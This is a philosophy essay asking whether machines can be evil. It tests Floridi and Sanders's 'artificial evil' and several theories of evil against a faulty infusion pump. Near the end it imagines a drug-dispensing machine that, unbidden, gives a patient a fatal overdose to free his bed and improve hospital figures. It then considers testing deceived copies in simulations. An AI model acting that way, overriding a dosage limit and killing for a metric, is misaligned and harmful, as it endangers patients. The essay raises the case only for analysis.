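They classify agents by whether they are natural or artificial and by whether they are autonomous, which here means having some control over what they do. People and animals are natural and autonomous, while floods are natural but not autonomous. Robots and computer viruses are artificial and autonomous, while traffic and inflation are artificial but not autonomous. Moral evil comes from natural autonomous agents that are responsible for it. Natural evil comes from natural agents that are not autonomous, such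 as floods, or that are autonomous but not responsible, such as animals. Artificial evil comes from artificial agents, whether or not they are autonomous.

Floridi and Sanders consider the objection that artificial evil is really moral evil, because people make the machines. They accept this for things like pollution, which depends directly on what people do, but not for programs that learn or make some choices at random. They say that someone who gives a man a coin is hardly responsible for what the man decides by tossing it. That seems right about the giver, but a hospital that set doses by tossing a coin would be responsible for the results.

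The new category of artificial evil is useful if it leads investigators to examine software as well as people and natural causes. But it mixes the question of where an agent came from with the question of whether it is responsible. Floridi and Sanders count extraterrestrials and angels as natural agents, so if a Martian plans and commits a murder, that is moral evil. If a robot committed the same murder with the same understanding, it would be artificial evil, because somebody built the robot. For today's machines, artificial evil is much like natural evil, since in both cases the source of the harm isn't responsible for it. Calling the harm these machines cause artificial evil therefore doesn't mean that the machines are evil, just as calling an earthquake a natural evil doesn't mean that the earthquake is evil.

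### Severe and unnecessary damage

According to the 2001 paper, an action is evil if it damages the welfare of whoever or whatever it affects "severely and unnecessarily", or if it could do so. Floridi and Sanders prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system, and they want the definition to cover things like files.

The infusion pump meets this definition when it gives an overdose. The damage is severe, and it is unnecessary because a smaller dose would have relieved the pain. The pump doesn't have to compare the two doses itself, since the hospital's pharmacists can do that.

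The adverbs "severely" and "unnecessarily" exclude a lot of minor or justified damage. A dentist who drills a tooth damages it, but she has to. An email filter that hides a newsletter does unnecessary but minor damage. However, Floridi and Sanders then shorten their definition to "any patient-unfriendly message", which includes hiding the newsletter. A message here is an action, and a patient is whatever the action affects.

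Their later criteria are closer to the short version, since criterion (O) sets no minimum for the damage. In his 2013 book, Floridi says that an email filter acts in a morally bad way if it misfiles any message, and he there refers readers to his chapter on artificial evil. So a term that he and Sanders introduced with cases of danger to life now also covers misfiled email. This is likely to mislead people, because someone who hears that a program has done evil is unlikely to think of a misfiled newsletter.

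The number of evil actions that make an agent evil also changed. In 2001, most of the agent's actions had to be evil. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) required only one, and Floridi softened the wording in 2013. The strict rule of 2004 may owe something to how computer scientists check programs. In another passage of the 2001 paper, Floridi and Sanders describe a program's action by how it changes the data in a computer, and they rank the possible states of the data from better to worse. The action is good if it never leaves the data in a worse state than before, and evil if it does so in even one case. They call this "a matter of proof or counterexample". Suppose a program tidies a disk by removing data that nobody can reach any more. If one odd file name would make it delete a student's thesis instead, its action is evil, even if no student ever chooses that name.

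This is a sensible standard of correctness for programs. A program that sorts lists is incorrect if it gets even one list wrong, and its maker ought to fix it. But one bad act doesn't show that a person has a bad character. Nobody would conclude that a woman is evil because she told one cruel lie in sixty years.

### Evil in the narrow sense

Floridi and Sanders call "evil" "the most comprehensive expression of ethical disapproval". Many recent philosophers use the word only in the narrow sense. In *Concept of Evil* (2004), Marcus Singer mentions the standard account of evil as the antithesis of good but considers this sense too general for his topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that no term of condemnation is worse than "evil".

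According to the same encyclopedia entry, everyone accepts that an agent does evil in this narrow sense only if it is morally responsible for what it does, so a rattlesnake can't do evil. By the same reasoning, the pump can't either. But philosophers disagree about what else evil requires, and a machine without a mind could meet some of the other conditions they propose.

Claudia Card defines evil as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harm, produced by inexcusable wrongs". A harm is intolerable if it makes life not worth living from the victim's point of view. Severe pain or a lack of clean water can do this. Card leaves the wrongdoer's motives out of her definition to concentrate on relieving victims' suffering. This makes her closer to Floridi and Sanders, in this respect, than most writers on evil are.

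The pump can cause intolerable harm. A more advanced pump's software might even predict the harm by calculating how often a faulty sensor would lead to a fatal dose. But only someone who might have had an excuse can do an inexcusable wrong, and it makes no sense to ask what the pump's excuse was. Suppose the manufacturer's managers knew about the faulty sensor and sold the pump anyway. Card could then call the deaths evils, but the managers would be the evildoers.

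Other philosophers do consider motives. Todd Calder thinks someone who does evil must want her victim to suffer significant harm, or want something she can't have without that harm, for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if achieving it and causing the harm would be worse than doing neither. For example, a woman who poisons her guest for the insurance money has an unworthy goal, because it would be better if she didn't get the money and he lived. The pump has no desire to make anyone suffer for the sake of a goal.

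Kant's account of bad motives is stricter. He distinguished three stages in the corruption of the will. A frail person tries to do what is right but gives in to temptation. An impure person does what is right, but partly for some other reason. A perverse person puts self-interest above morality and does what is right only when it suits her. On this account, the shopkeeper who gives a child the right change for the sake of business has the worst kind of will a human can have. Most philosophers now think this can't be correct, since it would make him as evil as a man who tortures people for pleasure. But they agree with Kant that we have to know what moved someone to act before we can call her motive bad.

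Some theories define evil by something the wrongdoer lacks, which may seem to suit a machine better. Adam Morton thinks that evildoers lack the barriers that ought to stop people from even considering harming others. Eve Garrard has a similar idea about reasons. Suppose a man sees a child drowning in a shallow pond but walks past because he doesn't want to get his clothes dirty. The child's danger should have made his clothes irrelevant, but it carried no weight with him. It carries no weight with the pond either, but the man's indifference is terrible because he acts on reasons, and the child's danger should have been one of them.

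Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann is harder for critics of mindless morality to dismiss. Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Arendt reported on his 1961 trial and concluded that he had no monstrous motives, explaining his crimes by "sheer thoughtlessness". If she was right, a man can take part in one of the worst crimes in history while hardly reflecting on it. But Eichmann's thoughtlessness counts against him because he could have thought about what he was doing. Nobody would call the timetable for his trains thoughtless, since a timetable cannot think.

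### Evil people

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a person, rather than an action, evil. John Kekes holds that people are evil if they are regular sources of evil, and Floridi and Sanders say much the same about animals and machines. One objection is that a man who spends years planning a massacre and carries it out in one afternoon may well be evil, even though he isn't a regular source of evil actions.

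For this reason, most theorists look at what a person is disposed to do. Luke Russell argues that an evil person is strongly disposed to perform evil actions when nobody is deceiving, threatening or pressing her. He adds this condition because of experiments in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram got ordinary people to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Most of us might do the same if a scientist told us to, and Russell doesn't think most of us are evil.

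A machine can have a disposition to cause harm. If the pump would give an overdose whenever its sensor read zero, it has that disposition even if the sensor never fails. But Russell's condition is meant to show what someone does when she can do what she truly wants, and there is nothing the pump truly wants. Calder's account of evil people fits the pump even less well, because it depends entirely on desires. On his view, a sadist who longs to hurt people but is too cowardly to try could be an evil person without ever harming anyone, but Floridi and Sanders would find no evil action to judge him by.

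Kekes thinks that many evil actions are not autonomous and that we may still hold people responsible for them. He calls an action autonomous if the agent chooses it without being forced to, understands its significance and has judged it better than the alternatives. The last two conditions resemble reasoning and self-evaluation, so his view might seem to offer mindless morality more support.

Floridi and Sanders object that Kekes has to give up the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. They keep the principle and conclude that an evil action doesn't always reflect badly on the agent. That is better than blaming a computer virus, but we could instead say that the virus causes serious harm without doing anything evil in the narrow sense. Then we wouldn't have to blame the virus or deny that evil actions always reflect badly on the agent.

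### Good pumps and good agents

The word "good" is easier to apply to machines. Peter Geach explained why in *Good and Evil* (1956), where he distinguished two ways adjectives work. A red book is a book and is red. But we can't say that a big flea is a flea and is big, because a flea is an animal, so a big flea would then be a big animal. We have to know that we are talking about fleas to know what "big" means here. Geach argued that "good" and "bad" always work like "big".

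So "good" takes its standard from the noun that follows it. A good knife cuts well, and a good doctor heals people. The doctor has to understand her patients' illnesses, but only because medicine requires it. A good infusion pump gives accurate doses and sounds an alarm when the tube is blocked, and it can do all this without understanding anything. ("Machine" by itself supplies hardly any standard. If someone asks whether a thing is a good machine, we have to ask what it is for.)

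A pump that keeps giving the wrong dose is a bad pump, and by Floridi and Sanders's criteria it is also an agent. It doesn't follow that it is a bad agent, just as it doesn't follow that a small elephant is a small animal. If "agent" means something interactive, autonomous and adaptable, a good agent is presumably one that interacts, acts autonomously and adapts well. A computer virus that quickly learns to avoid detection is then an excellent agent. Floridi and Sanders therefore need a separate moral standard, which they supply with the threshold.

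In the standard sense, a moral agent is a being that can act in the light of right and wrong, and it is morally good or bad according to how well it does this. The pump doesn't do this at all, so it is neither a good moral agent nor a bad one. Someone may still use "morally good agent" to mean an agent with morally good effects. The pump then needs no special capacity to qualify, but that person is praising its effects.

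In the 1960s, the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright distinguished several kinds of goodness. A good knife is good as an instrument. A good chess player is good at something, which von Wright called technical goodness. A good heart, in the medical sense, does what the body needs it to do. Good advice is useful to whoever takes it, and a good dinner is enjoyable. He thought moral goodness had to be explained by the good or harm that actions do to others and by what the agent intends or foresees, rather than treated as a further kind alongside these.

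Machines can have several of these kinds of goodness. The pump is good as an instrument and useful to the hospital, and a chess program may be better at chess than any human. Floridi points out that the international chess federation uses the same system to rate human and artificial players, and he asks whether we could do something similar for ethics. He goes through a code of ethics for computing professionals and finds that its general rules, such as avoiding harm and being honest, all make sense for artificial agents.

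A single rating works in chess because only results count. If a program wins, it doesn't matter whether it wanted to win or knew that it was playing. We could also rate machines by how much harm they avoid, and hospitals would find those ratings useful. It is less clear that we could rate honesty this way. A talking clock that always gives the right time is accurate, but it isn't honest, because it never had anything to hide. A rating based on results would also give full marks to Kant's shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because it is good for business.

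### Evil instruments

Some philosophers reply to Geach that not every use of "bad" or "evil" takes its standard from a noun. A thumbscrew that is easy to use and very painful may be a very good thumbscrew, but we may still call it an evil thing without meaning that it is defective.

Comparing the thumbscrew with an evil institution helps make sense of this. Card calls a social practice such as slavery evil if its normal operation will foreseeably lead to intolerable harm and nothing justifies or excuses this. A practice can meet this definition even though it can't understand norms. Card also applied her account to marriage, because she thought marriage foreseeably leads to domestic abuse. Calder objects that an institution is evil only if intolerable harm is an essential part of it, as it is of genocide but not of marriage.

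If we extend Calder's condition to instruments, the thumbscrew is evil because its purpose is to cause severe pain. An infusion pump normally serves to relieve pain, so it isn't evil, even if a fault makes it kill someone. If a secret police force ordered pumps for poisoning its prisoners, we could reasonably call those pumps evil. They would most deserve to be called evil when they worked perfectly, whereas on the threshold account a machine becomes evil when it exceeds the limit people set for it.

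In this sense, a machine can be evil without being able to reason or judge itself. But when we call the police pump evil, we are condemning what people made it for and what they do with it. Brey argues that we can assess artifacts ethically without attributing moral agency to them. For example, we can want the police pump destroyed without deciding whether it is an agent.

### What a speaker does in calling a machine evil

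Suppose the infusion pump has killed a woman, and her son says, "That pump is evil." Philosophers who study moral language would disagree about what he is doing when he says this.

To a moral realist, calling the pump evil is a claim about the pump that is true or false whatever anyone feels about it. But realism alone doesn't imply that the claim is true. It may be true of a pump that keeps killing people if an agent is evil when it regularly causes severe and unnecessary damage, but it is false if evil is a fault in the will. Two realists could therefore disagree about whether any moral facts are about pumps.

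An expressivist thinks the son is mainly expressing an attitude. A. J. Ayer said that if I tell a man he was wrong to steal some money, I state only that he stole it, as if in a tone of horror. Just as people swear at printers, the son can express his horror whether or not the pump understands anything.

We can still ask whether the attitude makes sense. The son may feel dread, which is reasonable towards anything that kills people. He may also resent the pump as he would resent the nurse who murdered her patient. Allan Gibbard, a later expressivist, held that an act is morally wrong when it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. It makes no sense for the pump to feel guilty. So an expressivist can accept most of the objection to mindless morality by treating it as a view about which feelings are appropriate towards which things.

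Nieswandt (2018) writes in *Peter Geach's Ethics* that Geach's argument about "good" led him to reject expressivism. Geach could point to a burglar who calls a lock good while wishing it were worse. The burglar is describing the lock by the standard of locks, without approving of it. The argument is less convincing for "evil", since hardly anyone calls a thing evil without condemning it.

Nieswandt adds that the argument also led Geach to reject the kind of realism that treats goodness as a special property outside the natural world. If a good lock and a good doctor are good by different standards, we needn't suppose that they share such a property. The same may be true of a bad pump and a bad woman. If the son calls the pump "evil" and the police call a poisoner "evil", they may be attributing quite different properties.

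An error theorist, such as J. L. Mackie, agrees with the realist that the son is making a claim, but thinks that all claims of this kind are false. People who make them suppose that there are objective values which everyone has reason to obey, and Mackie argued that no such values exist. On his view, it is false that either the pump or the murderous nurse is evil. An error theorist can still think that the son has made a further mistake, because a pump is the wrong sort of thing to be evil, just as someone who doesn't believe in witches can still think that a broomstick is the wrong sort of thing to be one.

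So none of these theories by itself implies that a machine must understand norms to be evil. Depending on the theory, we still have to decide what evil is, which attitudes make sense, or what sort of thing could be evil if anything were.

Other sceptics accept "wrong" and "bad" and object only to "evil". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Inga Clendinnen and Philip Cole hold that "evil" explains nothing, and that people who call a killer evil are often just saying that they can't understand him. The objection is stronger for machines. If the hospital's engineers decided that the pump was evil, they would still not know which part to replace. An engineer might call "artificial evil" an admission of ignorance, which is how Floridi and Sanders dismissed "technical incident".

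Garrard defends the word "evil" by arguing that evil actions come from a particular kind of motive, so calling an action evil does partly explain it. Her defence applies to the nurse if she killed her patient out of hatred, but not to the pump, which had no motive.

### Five senses and four cases

We can apply different senses of "evil" or "bad" to three cases. The infusion pump gives a fatal overdose because its sensor is faulty. A dog bites a postman. A woman fatally poisons her guest to collect his life insurance.

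In the fourth case, which is imaginary, a machine controls all the drugs in a hospital and can explain why nobody should give a patient more than 5 mg. It notices that if Mr Bell died, his bed would be free and the hospital's figures would improve. It recognises that his life is a strong reason not to kill him, decides that it cares more about the figures, and gives him 50 mg. Nobody told it to do this, and when it later reviews its decision, it has no regret.

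| Sense | Infusion pump | Dog that bites | Human poisoner | Machine that rejects the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongful action | No, though the maker may have done wrong | No, though the owner may have done wrong | Yes | Yes, if moral standards apply to it |
| Defective product | Yes | No, since it isn't a product | No, since she isn't a product | Probably |
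| Bad motive | No, since it has no motives | Possibly, but fear is more likely | Yes | Yes, if it really cares about the figures |
| Evil character | No | No | Possibly, depending on what else she is disposed to do | Possibly, for the same reason |

The dog's motive is uncertain because Rowlands may be right that some animals act for moral reasons. If a dog can be kind, perhaps it can also be cruel. But most dogs that bite postmen probably do so out of fear or to defend the house, and neither is a bad motive.

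The imaginary machine can act wrongly only if it is subject to moral standards. Himma says that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour under them. The machine seems a plausible candidate, since it could explain what it did and understand why Mr Bell's family was angry. But Himma would also require it to be conscious. If he is right, the machine's action is no more wrongful than the pump's, however well it can argue.

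Rejecting a norm isn't enough to make the machine evil. Huck Finn rejected one when he lied to protect Jim. If the machine had broken the 5 mg limit because a dying patient was in agony and nothing else would help, we might think better of it than of a machine that kept to the limit. In the imaginary case, the machine is at fault because it understood why Mr Bell's life mattered and killed him for the sake of some statistics.

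Its makers would probably call the drug dispenser defective because it kills patients, and they would have a point. But it could also be bad in another way, just as a judge who takes bribes is both a bad judge and a bad man. If the defect came from its training, the makers might argue that the machine wasn't to blame. Susan Wolf describes a similar case, in which a brutal dictator brings up his son Jojo to see nothing wrong with torture. She thinks Jojo isn't responsible for torturing people, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. That excuse might apply to a machine that had learnt to regard patients as obstacles, but it doesn't apply to this one, which could see what was wrong with killing Mr Bell.

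The hardest question is whether the machine has an evil character. One murder doesn't settle this for the machine or for the poisoner. A court can look only at the poisoner's past and guess what else she would do. Engineers could put copies of the machine in a thousand simulated hospitals, some with spare beds and some without, to see how many more patients they would kill and why. They would have to deceive the copies into believing the patients were real. Russell's account excludes what people do when deceived, but that exclusion probably shouldn't apply here, because a copy that kills Mr Bell to free his bed, believing he is real, has shown that it is willing to kill a real man for that reason.
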